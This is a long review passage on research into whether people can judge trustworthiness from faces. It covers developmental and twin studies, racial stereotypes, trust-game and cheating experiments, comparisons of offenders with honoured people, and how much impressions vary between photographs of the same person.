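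Siddique and colleagues combined ten studies that compared 1,325 children aged 3 to 12 with 851 adults. Children aged 3 to 5 tended to trust the same faces as adults, but most of the studies found that agreement with adults grew with age. Children's impressions became adult-like only between 10 and 13. The researchers called impressions adult-like when they showed no statistically significant difference from adults' impressions. Small studies can easily miss a real difference, which may be why a few found none even at 3 or 4.

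An early start and slow improvement fit several explanations. Siddique and colleagues note that over the same years children get better at reading expressions, and expressions come to have more influence on whom they trust. Overgeneralization would predict this. Cultural learning would also take years, and it can start early, as with the glasses stereotype, which also appears at around age 3 to 5.

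Babies should be better evidence, as they have had little time to learn from storybooks. In one experiment, seven-month-old infants paid more attention to faces that American adults found trustworthy. In another, six- to eight-month-olds did the same, but only when the faces also looked dominant. Cook and colleagues object that in both experiments the trustworthy faces seemed to be smiling faintly and the untrustworthy ones seemed slightly angry. Infants of that age already understand expressions to some extent, so they may have just preferred happy faces. The same objection applies to many studies of older children that used computer-generated faces described as neutral.

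Cook and colleagues want researchers to separate impressions based on expression from those based on fixed features, such as the width of the face. People around the world make and understand expressions in broadly similar ways, so it is not surprising that they agree that smiling strangers seem nicer, and this agreement is not evidence for an inherited trustworthiness detector. Impressions based on fixed features might vary more between cultures, but most studies mix the two.

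In the 45-country study *Little Between-Region and Between-Country Variance When People Form Impressions of Others*, culture accounted for at most 5 percent of the variance for any trait. This is hard to explain if each country teaches its own associations between faces and traits, but less so if the relevant films and picture books circulate worldwide. A better test would use people who have seen few of them, such as the Tsimane', who live in relative isolation in the Bolivian rainforest. In a study described by Cook and colleagues, American students agreed strongly about the warmth and dominance of White faces, while Tsimane' adults judging the same faces showed little or no agreement. This is among the best evidence for cultural learning, though unfamiliarity with White faces or with rating scales could also have lowered agreement.

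### What twins can and can't show

*Individual differences in trust evaluations are shaped mostly by environments, not genes* (Sutherland, Burton and colleagues, 2020) examined why people judge faces differently. According to *Once bitten, twice shy*, the University of Aberdeen's public summary, 1,264 twins rated faces for trustworthiness, attractiveness and dominance.

Sutherland and colleagues found that personal experiences not shared with a twin accounted for most of the differences in people's trustworthiness ratings, whereas differences in the ability to recognize faces come mostly from genes. *Understanding trait impressions from faces* mentions two large twin studies that reached this conclusion about impressions. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people, so if genes shaped taste in faces, identical twins would agree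 with each other more than fraternal twins do. If the family home shaped it, twins of both kinds would agree with each other more than strangers do. Differences between identical twins who grew up together must come from experiences that only one of them had, or from measurement noise.

The twin study does not rule out an inherited trustworthiness detector, because twin studies only explain differences between people. Genes give almost everyone two eyes, yet they explain hardly any of the variation in how many eyes people have, since most people who lack one lost it to injury or disease. A detector that worked identically in everyone would likewise produce no differences for a twin study to trace. Neither would cultural learning that all the twins shared, such as growing up with the same films. The study therefore explains personal taste, which makes up a large share of any one person's impression,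 but not the origin of the part people share.

Lee, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Facial Trustworthiness is Associated with Heritable Aspects of Face Shape*, analyzed photographs of 1,320 twins and siblings and found a significant genetic component in how trustworthy their faces looked. This is consistent with the other twin study, because genes help shape the face being judged, while experience shapes much of what is particular to each judge's reaction.

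Laboratory experiments show how such experience might shape impressions. When people learn that someone did something kind or cruel, they judge that person accordingly. Todorov and colleagues report that the judgment spreads to new faces made to slightly resemble the first, even if the experimenter tells people to ignore the resemblance. People also trust a face more when the experimenter has secretly blended a little of their own face into it.

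### Passing the stereotype down a chain

In *Iterated learning reveals stereotypes of facial trustworthiness*, Uddenberg, Thompson and colleagues (2023) investigated why people keep relying on facial impressions even if they are mostly wrong. Their experiment worked like the children's game of telephone. Each participant looked at 30 artificial faces and learned how much of a dollar each person had supposedly given to a partner. The participant then recalled the amounts for 15 of these faces and guessed them for 15 new ones. The next participant learned from those 30 answers, and so on through ten people.

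The first person in each chain learned one of four patterns: people who looked more trustworthy gave more, they gave less, the amounts rose and fell in a wave, or the amounts were random. There were ten chains for each pattern and 400 participants in all.

The method relies on people filling gaps in their memory with what they expect. If each participant's answers fell a tenth of the way from what they were taught to what they already expected, about 35 percent of the original lesson (0.9 to the power 10) would remain after ten people, and expectation would have replaced the rest. A long enough chain should therefore end at what the participants already believed, provided they all believed roughly the same thing.

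The researchers compared the first three people in each chain with the last three. The correlations given here are converted back from the scale on which they averaged the results. In chains that began with the stereotype, the correlation between a trustworthy appearance and generosity was about .80 at the end. It rose from about .27 to .66 in chains that began with random amounts and from about .17 to .35 in chains that began with the wave. Where the first participant had learned the exact reverse of the stereotype, it went from about −.73 to −.14. Three of the four kinds of chain thus ended with a clear stereotype. The fourth had lost most of the opposite pattern, and the researchers expect that its correlation would have become positive in a longer chain.

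To rule out the possibility that people simply like any pattern in which two quantities rise together, the researchers ran 60 more chains, starting from random amounts, and asked participants in half of them how much each person had kept instead of how much they had given. By the end of these chains, participants thought that trustworthy-looking people had kept less (a correlation of about −.43). In the chains about giving, the correlation reached about .39, well short of the .66 in the first experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

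The faces ranged from 6 standard deviations below average to 6 above, far beyond what people see in daily life, and the researchers acknowledge that the extreme ones carry traces of expression. The money game also measured generosity, because the people in it supposedly divided a dollar they had been given, and nobody had trusted them with anything. Still, the experiment shows that a belief about faces can spread and survive without evidence, and even against fairly strong evidence. It can't show where the belief came from, because the participants were adults who already held it, and a stereotype learned from films would have shifted the chains in the same direction as an inherited one.

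The evidence gives little reason to believe that people inherit a detector for trustworthiness. Misread expressions can explain why children form these impressions early, as well as much of the agreement between cultures. Cultural learning can explain others, such as the impression about glasses. Researchers don't know how much each contributes to the rest, especially to impressions based on the fixed shape of a face.

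### Race and prejudice

The standard face models leave out race. Oosterhof and Todorov set FaceGen to produce only European faces so that racial stereotypes would not affect the ratings. Their model therefore describes what makes a White face look trustworthy to students at an American university. Uddenberg and colleagues, who used the same model, note that most of the scans used to build FaceGen also came from White people, so their experiment could not test how racial stereotypes spread.

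Studies that do include race suggest that it affects impressions differently from a smile or a low brow. A feature such as mouth shape shifts an impression by degrees. But in a 1950s experiment that Todorov and colleagues describe, Secord and his co-workers found that once people had classified a face as African American, they applied the full stereotype, however African American the face looked. Secord regarded this as another way of inferring traits from a face, in which people put the person in a group and then attribute to them whatever they believe about the group.

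The beliefs can be unconscious. Todorov and colleagues cite research from 2011 in which people's implicit ethnic biases predicted how trustworthy they found faces. Researchers usually measure such biases by testing how quickly people pair faces from different groups with good and bad words.

Familiarity may also affect who looks trustworthy, even without any hostile belief. People who mostly see faces of their own group form a mental average that resembles that group, so faces from other groups seem less typical and therefore less trustworthy. Todorov and colleagues say that this can partly explain why people prefer faces from their own group. People may also learn such impressions from their culture. Cook and colleagues give the example of antisemitic propaganda, which repeatedly paired pale, large-nosed faces with greed and cunning, so that even people who had never met a Jewish person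 could learn the false association.

Cook and colleagues also argue that the field's choice of faces and raters has exaggerated how much people agree. Most studies have asked White participants in Western countries to judge White faces, and some have excluded people of color as raters. Evidence that impressions vary with the perceiver's ethnicity supports this criticism. However, a racially mixed set of faces could also increase agreement among perceivers who share a racial stereotype.

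## Tests in trust games and cheating experiments

In some laboratory tests, people have picked out cheats from photographs slightly more often than they would by chance, while in others they have done no better than guessing. Several of the best-known successes rely on the same set of photographs.

### The reported successes

An early success with still pictures came from Belgium. In *You can judge a book by its cover*, Verplaetse, Vanneste and Braeckman had 112 people play a prisoner's dilemma for real money. Two players who could not see each other chose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each got 3 euros, and if both defected, each got 1. If only one defected, that player got 5 and the other got nothing. Defecting paid more whatever the other player did, and 48 percent of the players defected.

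The researchers took a neutral picture of every player before the game, and a webcam took two more as the player clicked on a decision, first in a practice round without money and then in the real round. Then 106 students looked at a selection of these pictures for five seconds each and guessed who had cooperated. They judged 48 percent of the neutral pictures and 52 to 53 percent of the practice pictures correctly, which is no better than guessing. With pictures from the real round, they recognized 59 percent of the cooperators and 66 percent of the defectors.

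In a second experiment, 28 students judged the pictures alone at a computer instead of together in a classroom. If the first experiment had used a player's practice picture, the researchers now used the one from the real round, and vice versa, in case they had happened to pick defectors with shifty features the first time. The students again recognized 66 percent of the defectors in real-round pictures, but only 52 percent of the cooperators.

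Verplaetse and colleagues concluded that a person's fixed features don't reveal a cheat but an expression at the moment of cheating can, perhaps because it shows anxiety, guilt or greed. A parent choosing a babysitter from an ordinary photograph doesn't see that moment. Guilt may also have been unusually easy to see in this experiment, because everybody had read before playing that taking the 5 euros "hardly even seems moral". The 66 percent in the second experiment came from only nine photographs of defectors.

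The claim that people can detect trustworthiness from a neutral photograph comes largely from a team in France. In *The Modular Nature of Trustworthiness Detection*, Bonnefon, De Neys and Hopfensitz (2012) report five trust-game studies in which people detected trustworthy partners from their faces. More intelligent participants were no better at it, and the task took no mental effort. The researchers call the ability "modular", meaning roughly that it works by itself and deliberate thought doesn't affect it. Participants did worse when the pictures included hair and clothing, which the researchers attribute to a greater reliance on conscious judgment, yet most people preferred to decide from such pictures.

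According to a later paper, the photographs came from an earlier project in which 84 young adults played as trustees and recorded videos introducing themselves. A research assistant who didn't know how they had played took the most neutral frame from each video, and the team cropped it to the face and made it black and white. The five studies used 60 of these pictures. Because the people were talking to a camera, the frames may retain traces of expression, which would make them a little more like the Belgian webcam pictures than like passport photographs.

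De Neys, Hopfensitz and Bonnefon (2015), in *Adolescents gradually improve at detecting trustworthiness from the facial features*, reused 14 of the pictures in two Belgian schools. The 540 pupils, aged 13 to 18, decided whether to send each trustee 4 euros, which were imaginary because the school boards wouldn't allow real money. Six of the trustees had returned half of the tripled money, six had kept everything, and two were fillers. Pupils aged 13 sent money to 48 percent of the reliable trustees and 41 percent of the cheats. Those aged 18 sent it to 56 percent and 36 percent, respectively.

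The researchers scored each pupil with the sensitivity index d′, which measures how well somebody tells two groups apart:

d′ = Z(share of reliable trustees trusted) − Z(share of cheats trusted).

Z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so a pupil who trusts both groups equally often scores 0. The average score rose from .22 at age 13 to .55 at age 18. The 18-year-olds made the right decision about 60 percent of the time.

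De Neys and colleagues had picked the 12 trustees because adults in the earlier studies had judged them most accurately. Even if faces carried no information about behavior, some of the reliable people among 60 trustees would happen to look honest, and some of the cheats would happen to look shifty. If a researcher keeps only those, anyone who shares the usual stereotypes will seem to detect trustworthiness. The team reasonably wanted a strong effect so they could see how it changed with age, but they may have measured how far teenagers had come to agree with adults about faces. Studies of younger children also show improvement in agreement rather than accuracy.

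In two 2017 studies by the French team, participants' decisions beat chance when they saw a face for 100 milliseconds but not when they saw it for 33. These studies have the same problem because, according to Jaeger and colleagues, they also used the trustees whom people had judged most accurately before. Since 100 milliseconds is enough to form the usual impression, participants would be expected to succeed with faces chosen this way, whether or not the impression is accurate in general.

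*Accuracy in discrimination of self-reported cooperators using static facial information* reports a study of 193 people in which Little, Jones and colleagues asked participants what they would do in a prisoner's dilemma. They blended the faces of those most and least likely to cooperate into two composites. Perceivers judged the composite of cooperators more cooperative, and ratings of individual faces also showed some accuracy. But the study measured cooperation only by what people said they would do. People who like to appear agreeable might look friendlier in a photograph and also give the friendlier answer, without being any more honest when money is at stake.

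The claimed hit rate for this line of work is about 55 percent, and the French team has become more cautious over time. Their 2017 review, *Can We Detect Cooperators by Looking at Their Face?*, says that people can detect cooperators with some accuracy after meeting them or watching them on video, but find it harder from pictures. *Age-related neural correlates of facial trustworthiness detection during economic interaction* (Salvia, Mevel and colleagues, 2020), whose co-authors include Bonnefon and Hopfensitz, says that adults "seem to have some minimal ability".

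### Real money and new faces in Zurich

Jaeger and colleagues wanted a test that used none of the photographs from earlier tests and paid everyone for their decisions. In the first study, 131 students played the trust game in Mara's role from the earlier example. They sent either 10 francs or nothing to each of 31 trustees, whom they knew only from cropped photographs. The original photographs were shown to 56 students and altered ones to the other 75.

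The trustors acted on looks. Those who saw the original pictures sent money more often to trustees they rated as trustworthy. But they gave the ratings after the game, so they may have rated some people highly because they had already trusted them. The link remained when the researchers instead used the average rating each face received from all raters.

The altered pictures provided stronger evidence. The researchers used morphing software to shift the shape of each trustee's face by 30 percent towards a computer-generated trustworthy or untrustworthy face, built from the 2008 model described earlier. Each trustor saw only one version of each trustee. On a seven-point scale, the trustworthy versions averaged 3.25 and the untrustworthy versions 2.32. The odds of sending money (the chance of sending it divided by the chance of keeping it) were 2.7 times as high for the trustworthy version.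 A trustor who would send money to the untrustworthy version half the time would send it to the trustworthy version about 73 percent of the time, even though both versions showed the same trustee, who would return the same amount.

The researchers tested accuracy by checking whether the 56 trustors with original pictures sent money more often to trustees who returned more, and found no measurable tendency to do so. A trustee who returned one standard deviation more than another had 1.05 times the odds of receiving money (95 percent confidence interval 0.89 to 1.23). If a trustor had an even chance of sending money to the less generous trustee, the chance for the more generous one would be about 51 percent, with an interval from 47 to 55 percent.

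Their earnings show how little the faces helped:

| How the trustor decides | Total over 31 rounds (francs) |
|---|---|
| Never sends the money | 310.0 |
| Decides at random | 260.1 |
| Sees the faces (average of the 56 trustors) | 257.1 |
| Always sends the money | 210.0 |

The totals exclude the 2 francs per round that a trustor keeps either way. A trustor who never sends money keeps 10 francs in each of 31 rounds, or 310 in total. The trustees returned 6.78 francs on average, and nine of the 31 never returned anything, so a trustor who always sends ends up with 31 × 6.78, or about 210. Deciding at random gives a total halfway between the two.

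The trustors who saw the faces earned slightly less than random choices would have, but the difference was not significant. They earned less because they sent money in slightly more than half of rounds (54.09 percent), and sending lost money on average. Someone who sent money that often without seeing any faces would expect to earn 310 − 0.5409 × 100, or about 256 francs. By this calculation, seeing the faces was worth about 1 franc over the whole game.

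Trustors would have lost money even with a hit rate of 55 percent. If half of 200 trustees return 15 francs and the other half return nothing, a trustor who sends 10 francs gains 5 or loses 10 each time. With a hit rate of 55 percent, the trustor sends money to 55 reliable trustees and 45 cheats, and loses 175 francs (275 − 450). Deciding by coin flip would lose 250 francs on average, and never sending would lose nothing. To break even in this game, the trustor would need a hit rate of two thirds.

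Knowing the base rate, meaning how common reliable trustees were in the group, would have been more useful. In Zurich most trustees were not worth trusting, but base rates vary a lot between groups. In a trust game at the University of Münster, trustees returned a little over half of what they received, so a trustor who always sent everything would have done well there. The Zurich trustors could learn nothing useful from photographs of the trustees' faces about which kind of group they had met.

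People may also send money for reasons other than expecting it back, such as feeling that it is rude to treat a stranger as dishonest. Jaeger and colleagues therefore ran a second study, in which 266 other students only guessed how much each trustee had returned and earned more for better guesses. For each additional standard deviation (about 7 francs) that a trustee had returned, guesses rose by 0.04 francs among the 174 students who saw cropped pictures and fell by 0.10 francs among the 92 who saw uncropped ones. Neither change differs significantly from zero.

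### How strong the Zurich evidence is

Failing to find an effect does not show that there is none, so the Zurich team also calculated Bayes factors. A Bayes factor measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. The main test gave a Bayes factor of 34.5 in favor of no link between trust and trustworthiness, which the researchers call very strong evidence.

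They got the number by comparing how well two statistical models fit, one that included the trustees' real behavior and one that left it out. When two models differ by a single effect, their method comes to roughly

Bayes factor for no effect ≈ √n × exp(−z²/2),

where n is the number of decisions and z is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. With 1,736 decisions and a z of 0.048 / 0.075 = 0.64, this gives 41.7 × 0.81, or about 34.

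The result depends heavily on the choice of n. The 1,736 decisions came from 56 people looking at the same 31 trustees, and the amount returned varied only between trustees. Using 31 as n would give a Bayes factor of about 4.5, which is only moderate evidence. The Zurich data are therefore fairly strong evidence that these trustors couldn't read these 31 faces, but much weaker evidence that nobody can read faces in general. The researchers call for larger and more varied samples of both targets and perceivers, since everyone in the study was fairly young and came from one university's participant pool.

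However, when the trustors in the first study rated the photographs after the game, they gave slightly higher ratings to trustees who had returned more (a coefficient of 0.078, p = .004). The Bayes factor still favored no link by about 10 to 1, which can happen when an effect is detectable but very small. In the second study, the corresponding link was not significant for either cropped or uncropped pictures. The French team argues that people detect trustworthiness by intuition when they decide whom to trust, and that conscious judgments are inaccurate. The Zurich results fit poorly with this theory, because the only hint of accuracy was in the conscious ratings, not in the decisions.

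### Students tempted to cheat

A trustee who keeps the money in a trust game breaks no rules, so Rule and colleagues studied a more ordinary kind of dishonesty by giving students a chance to cheat on a test.

The researchers told 46 undergraduates that they would take part in a series of short experiments, and photographed them first. The students posed happy, angry and neutral faces, supposedly for a study of emotion. The real reason for the happy and angry poses was that people look less self-conscious in a neutral picture after making other faces. The students then did about 40 minutes of dull computer tasks. At the end, the experimenter handed each student a set of questions from the GRE, the American entrance exam for graduate school, and offered 100 dollars to whoever got the most right in five minutes. The experimenter set a ticking kitchen timer, told the student to stop at the bell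 and left the room.

The experimenter then watched through a one-way mirror behind a set of blinds, angled so that they looked closed from inside. When the bell rang, 26 of the 46 kept working, 12 of them for more than 30 seconds. Afterwards the experimenters explained the deception and raffled off the prize.

Fifty students at another university then rated the photographs for trustworthiness. Their average ratings were almost unrelated to whether the person had cheated (a correlation of .06) and to how long the cheaters had kept cheating. In case "trustworthy" was too vague a word for cheating on a test, the researchers asked 31 more students how likely each person was to cheat on one. These ratings didn't predict cheating either. They correlated at .52 with the trustworthiness ratings, so the students had understood the two questions in a similar way.

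Raters judged other traits from the same photographs with some accuracy, which makes it less likely that the pictures were too poor to show anything. Ratings of how extraverted the students looked correlated at .30 with how extraverted they said they were, and ratings of intelligence correlated at .28 with their scores on the test questions, though the second correlation was only marginally significant. The students' own accounts of themselves were little help in judging their honesty. Those who cheated for longer tended to agree more strongly that they had never cheated on a test, though this result was also only marginally significant.

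Rule and colleagues also tested whether the brain might pick up something that ratings miss. They scanned the brains of 14 women who were judging only whether each of the 46 faces was symmetrical. Activity in the amygdala, a region that responds to faces people find especially trustworthy or untrustworthy, varied with how trustworthy the faces looked to the raters but had no relationship to who had cheated. With so few people scanned, a weak response to cheaters' faces could easily have gone unnoticed.

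### Other tests

In a 2013 study by Charles Efferson and Sonja Vogt, raters saw photographs of men who had played a game much like the trust game and guessed how they had behaved. The photographs did not help, and some raters would have done better by ignoring them and guessing that every man had repaid trust. In Zurich, too, a guess about the whole group was more accurate than judgments of individuals.

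In *Attributions of Trust and Trustworthiness* (2024), the political scientist Rick Wilson and the economist Catherine Eckel asked participants to guess from photographs how people had behaved in earlier trust games, both as trustor and as trustee. The participants showed little ability to do this, even though, according to Rice University's *Can you judge trustworthiness based on looks?*, they earned money for correct guesses. Their errors varied systematically with the gender, skin color and attractiveness of the person in the picture, so some people would regularly get less trust than they deserved and others more.

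Dilger, Müller and Müller (2017), in *Is Trustworthiness Written on the Face?*, ran the Münster game mentioned above during a first-year business lecture. The trustees decided in advance what they would return for each amount they might receive, which shows more about each person than a single decision. Students who had not played then rated the photographs, with about 31 trustworthiness ratings for each face. Among the 73 trustees analyzed, the ratings were practically unrelated to how much people returned. Trustees rated as more attractive returned slightly less, but the effect was weak and not significant at the 5 percent level. In an earlier trust game by Wilson and Eckel, attractive trustees had returned more. The stakes in Münster were also unusual, because the experimenters paid only two people in the hall, who received 100 and 140 euros.

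### Why the results differ

Cropping alone doesn't explain the split. The French team found that people could judge trustworthiness from faces only when hair and clothing were removed, and mainly for women's faces. In the same year, another group, led by Tognetti, found accurate judgments for men's faces but not women's, in pictures that included hair. If either pattern were real, the other study should have found something similar. Jaeger and colleagues tested both patterns and found no accuracy for men or women, whether the pictures were cropped or not.

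Chance can produce patterns like these. Suppose a researcher tests men and women separately, with cropped and uncropped pictures, and nobody can detect trustworthiness from any of them. Each of the four tests still has a 5 percent chance of a significant result, so if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 19 percent (1 − 0.95⁴). A second researcher who runs the same tests may well get a false positive in a different group.

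Inaccurate beliefs about men and women may also influence trust. *Effects of sex and sex-related facial traits on trust and trustworthiness* reports a newer experiment in which participants generally trusted women more than men, although the women were no more trustworthy. Participants also distrusted women with more feminine face shapes. Men with more masculine faces received more trust from women and less from men.

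The timing of the photograph probably explains part of the difference. Perceivers in the Belgian study succeeded with pictures taken at the moment of decision, but not with neutral pictures of players from the same game. The researchers in Zurich, Münster and the cheating study all asked for neutral expressions and found little or nothing. The French pictures fall somewhere between the two kinds, since they come from films of people introducing themselves. If timing does matter, perceivers can sometimes notice what a person is feeling or about to do, but they can't see a lasting tendency to be honest or dishonest. No study has photographed the same trustees both ways and shown the pictures to enough perceivers to settle the question, though the Belgian experiment comes close.

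How researchers count their samples is also a problem, because an experiment of this kind samples both perceivers and faces, and a result that would hold for new perceivers may not hold for new faces. In the cheating study, the correlation between a perceiver's ratings and who had cheated averaged 0.00 across the 50 perceivers, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −.04 to .04. Across the 46 targets, the correlation was .06, with an interval from about −.23 to .34. More perceivers would therefore be unlikely to do better with the same 46 students, but a different 46 students might have given a noticeably different result.

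This problem affects the successful studies just as much. Verplaetse and colleagues tested their hit rates against chance across perceivers, and De Neys and colleagues had 540 perceivers but only 12 faces that counted toward the result. Suppose that how often people trust a face is unrelated to behavior but varies from face to face with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The difference between the average for six reliable trustees and the average for six cheats would then vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 10 × √(2/6), or about 6 points. Hundreds of perceivers would measure that difference very precisely, so it would be significant in a test across perceivers.

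The small number of faces in these studies also makes it hard to rule out a weak link between impressions and behavior. If half the targets are trustworthy, a hit rate of 55 percent corresponds to a correlation of about .10 between one perceiver's decisions and the truth. Averaging over a panel removes noise and personal taste, so if two perceivers' ratings correlate at .20 and only the shared part of an impression is accurate, the panel's average would correlate with behavior at about .10 / √.20, or .22. A study with 46 targets would find a correlation of .22 significant only about three times in ten, and researchers would need about 160 targets to find it four times in five. The cheating study had 46, Zurich had 31 and Münster had 73.

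Rule and colleagues planned for much larger effects. They checked that they would have a good chance of detecting differences about as large as those reported in four earlier papers, including the Belgian one. Their results are therefore strong evidence against effects of that size, but only weak evidence against a hit rate of 55 percent. The same is true of the Zurich results. In both studies, though, individual perceivers, whose position is closer to that of an employer or a lender, gained no useful information from the faces.

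## Tests against records of crime, honours and everyday conduct

Several researchers have compared the faces of people known for doing great good with those of people known for serious crimes, because any faint sign of character in the face might be easier to see in people whose conduct was more extreme than keeping a stranger's 30 francs.

### Wanted criminals and Nobel laureates

In *Is the face a window to the soul?* (2008), the psychologist Stephen Porter and colleagues asked participants to rate the trustworthiness of 34 faces. Some belonged to criminals on the America's Most Wanted list, and the rest to people who had received the Nobel Peace Prize or a similar honor. Participants saw each face for a tenth of a second or for 30 seconds, and the extra time did not make them more accurate.

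Participants judged 62.7 percent of the honored people correctly but only 48.8 percent of the criminals, so they trusted about 51 percent of the criminals. On the d′ scale used for the Belgian pupils, their score was about .29, not far above the 13-year-olds' .22. The experimenters then explained who the two groups were and asked participants to sort the faces, and participants did slightly better than chance with both groups. Porter and his colleagues called the face "a rather opaque window to the soul", and Improbable Research highlighted the phrase in *Is the face a window to the soul?* (2017). Later papers have nevertheless cited the study as evidence that first impressions contain a kernel of truth.

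The comparison is difficult because the two groups differed in their photographs as well as their conduct. Newspapers and prize committees want a dignified portrait of a laureate, while the police photograph people at a distressing time. Rule and colleagues set out to measure how much difference the type of picture makes.

In the experiment described earlier, students rated unidentified Peace Prize winners mixed with minor celebrities who had been arrested. There were 38 of each, all white men, and the researchers cropped every picture to the head and converted it to grayscale. Thirty-nine students saw the celebrities' mug shots, and another 41 saw press photographs of the same celebrities.

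The laureates looked far more trustworthy than the people in the mug shots when shown alongside them, averaging 4.23 against 3.13 on the seven-point scale. The difference was about twice the typical spread of ratings within each group (Cohen's d = 2.10). The laureates and the celebrities had virtually the same average ratings, 3.96 and 4.02, when the laureates were shown alongside the press photographs.

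The gap went from 1.10 points in the laureates' favor to 0.06 in the celebrities', a change of 1.16. Of this, 0.89 arose because the same celebrities looked more trustworthy in press photographs than in mug shots. The other 0.27 came from the contrast effect already described, which raised the laureates' ratings.

Rule and colleagues put the effect size of the 2008 study at d = 0.78, so the type of picture could easily have produced the entire result, though this does not prove that it did. The celebrity experiment does not show that faces are uninformative either, because a publicity photograph may hide something visible in a mug shot. A fairer test would compare offenders and non-offenders from the same walk of life, photographed in the same way.

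### Executives and soldiers

Rule and colleagues ran two such tests. The first used professional portraits of 15 executives convicted of fraud, including Ken Lay of Enron and Dennis Kozlowski of Tyco, taken before their arrest or indictment. The researchers paired each man with his successor or an executive of the same rank at a competitor. The second compared 25 American soldiers convicted of war crimes, such as murder, rape or the mistreatment of prisoners, with 25 Purple Heart recipients of the same rank, race and sex. All the soldiers had posed for their pictures, none of which were mug shots, and each group had the same number of men in uniform. Fifty students rated each set.

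| Groups compared | Pictures | Average ratings | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laureates and arrested celebrities | Portraits and mug shots | 4.23 and 3.13 | 2.10 |
| Laureates and arrested celebrities | Portraits and press photographs | 3.96 and 4.02 | −0.11 |
| Other executives and convicted executives | Professional portraits | 3.97 and 3.85 | 0.24 |
| Purple Heart holders and war criminals | Posed photographs | 4.12 and 4.01 | 0.18 |

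Neither matched comparison showed a significant difference. Other raters also found no significant difference in how happy or attractive the men looked, so more cheerful expressions among the offenders are unlikely to have hidden a real difference.

Still, the studies had only 15 and 25 men per group. In both, the comparison men were rated as more trustworthy than the offenders, as they would be if such impressions held a kernel of truth. Combining the two differences, with more weight on the larger study, gives a d of about 0.2, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.24 to 0.64. The interval excludes the 0.78 of the 2008 study but not an effect half as large. With a d of 0.2, the panel would rate a randomly chosen comparison man as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen offender about 56 times in 100. Individual students did worse than the panel. In both studies, the correlation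 between a single student's ratings and the men's records averaged only .04.

The records are imperfect too. The United States awards the Purple Heart to members of the armed forces whom the enemy has wounded or killed, so the medal doesn't show that a soldier is honest. Its holders are still a reasonable sample of soldiers without a war-crimes conviction.

### Different photographs of the same person

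Most studies of first impressions use one photograph per person and assume that it represents the person's face well. Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) tested this assumption in *Variability in photos of the same face*. They gave 20 British students a shuffled deck of 40 photographs, 20 of each of two Dutch celebrities the students did not know, and asked them to group the pictures by person. The typical student sorted them into seven or eight people, and no student sorted them into two. Dutch participants who knew the two women sorted the deck almost perfectly.

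In another experiment, 40 British students rated the attractiveness of 20 unfamiliar Dutch celebrities in 400 photographs, 20 of each person. For any two celebrities, Jenkins and colleagues could find a pair of photographs that reversed the students' overall preference between them. The effect was weaker when women rated men, because they gave most of the men low scores. The researchers guessed that the same would apply to other judgments but did not test any.

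In *Misleading first impressions* (2014), Alexander Todorov and Jenny Porter (not the Porter of the 2008 study) tested how much impressions vary between pictures of the same person. They used well-lit pictures taken from the front, from a database built for developing face-recognition software. The people in it had been photographed on several occasions without being told what expression to adopt. Online participants rated the pictures for trustworthiness, competence, meanness and several other traits. Ratings of these traits varied about as much, or more, between pictures of one person as between different people. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Same Face, Many First Impressions*, the pictures of any one person differed only slightly, mostly in expression.

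Judgments of trustworthiness may be especially sensitive to the choice of picture. Gogan, Beaudry and Oldmeadow, in *Within-Person Variability in First Impressions From Faces*, had 95 participants rate 20 everyday photographs of each of 17 people. Across photographs of the same person, ratings of trustworthiness tended to vary most, followed by dominance and then attractiveness. This makes sense if impressions of trustworthiness depend heavily on how much a face resembles a smile or a scowl, which can change within seconds.

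A simple model shows what this does to a ranking. Treat the rating of a picture as the person's average over all their pictures plus a deviation for that particular picture, and let both parts vary equally. A single picture then correlates at 1/√2, or .71, with the person's average. If ratings follow a bell curve, the chance that one random picture each puts two random people in the right order is

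1/2 + arcsin(.71)/π = .75.

Ranking two people by their pictures gives the wrong order one time in four, even if the panel of raters is so large that their disagreements cancel out. The ranking is even less reliable if someone chooses the pictures. The best and worst of 20 pictures of one person typically differ by about 3.7 standard deviations, while two random people's averages typically differ by only about 1.1.

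A parent who picks a babysitter from two photographs is therefore influenced partly by which pictures the candidates used, and they may have chosen them carefully. In one of Todorov and Porter's experiments, participants preferred one picture of a man for a dating profile, another for a political campaign and a third for an audition as a film villain, even when they saw the pictures for only 40 milliseconds.

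Differences between photographs of the same person can distort tests of accuracy in either direction. If people's average looks correlated at .20 with their behavior, a study using one random picture of each person would show a correlation of only about .14, so some null results may understate a real link. Selected pictures can create a link where none exists. Todorov and colleagues note that Laird showed in 1927 how easy it is to pick photographs that make judges look accurate or inaccurate. They see the same weakness in a 2011 study of criminality that compared mug shots with photographs of students on campus, and in studies of sexual orientation that used pictures from dating websites, where people choose photographs to convey who they are.

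Demographic differences can also make judgments from faces look more accurate than they are. Todorov and colleagues describe a study in which people guessed which of two rival American candidates was the Republican and were right 56 percent of the time. Republican candidates are more often white, male and older than their opponents. When the researchers kept only contests between candidates of the same sex and ethnicity and within 25 years of each other in age, accuracy fell to chance, at 50.7 percent. The laureates and celebrities in the experiment by Rule and colleagues were all white men but were not matched for age.

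Strictly controlled pictures solve these problems but are less realistic. Anthony Lee and colleagues (2026) caution that it is still unclear whether judgments of facial photographs carry over to everyday encounters, where people also see posture, clothing and changing expressions.

### Volunteers for deception

Some studies have found a link between faces and conduct that the choice of photographs cannot easily explain. The one most relevant to trustworthiness is *The Kernel of Truth in Judgments of Deceptiveness* (Bond, Berry and Omar, 1994). The researchers photographed 133 undergraduates, then asked which of eight experiments they would take part in, six of which required deceiving somebody. The students could also write a dishonest letter to a stranger, so each scored from 0 to 7 for willingness to deceive. Twenty-two observers judged from the photographs how honest the students looked,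 and the students who looked dishonest had volunteered for more deception. Attractiveness and a babyish face did not explain the link.

The researchers took the photographs themselves, so nobody could submit a flattering one, but it is unclear what the score measures. Masip and Garrido (2001), in *Is There A Kernel Of Truth In Judgements Of Deceptiveness?*, repeated the study with 85 psychology students in Salamanca, 80 of them women, and asked those who refused to write the letter for their reasons. Of the 31 who refused, 22 said they were bad at lying and only 11 gave a moral objection. People may also lie for an experimenter to help science, as an actor would, and most of the Spanish students agreed to most of the deceptions.

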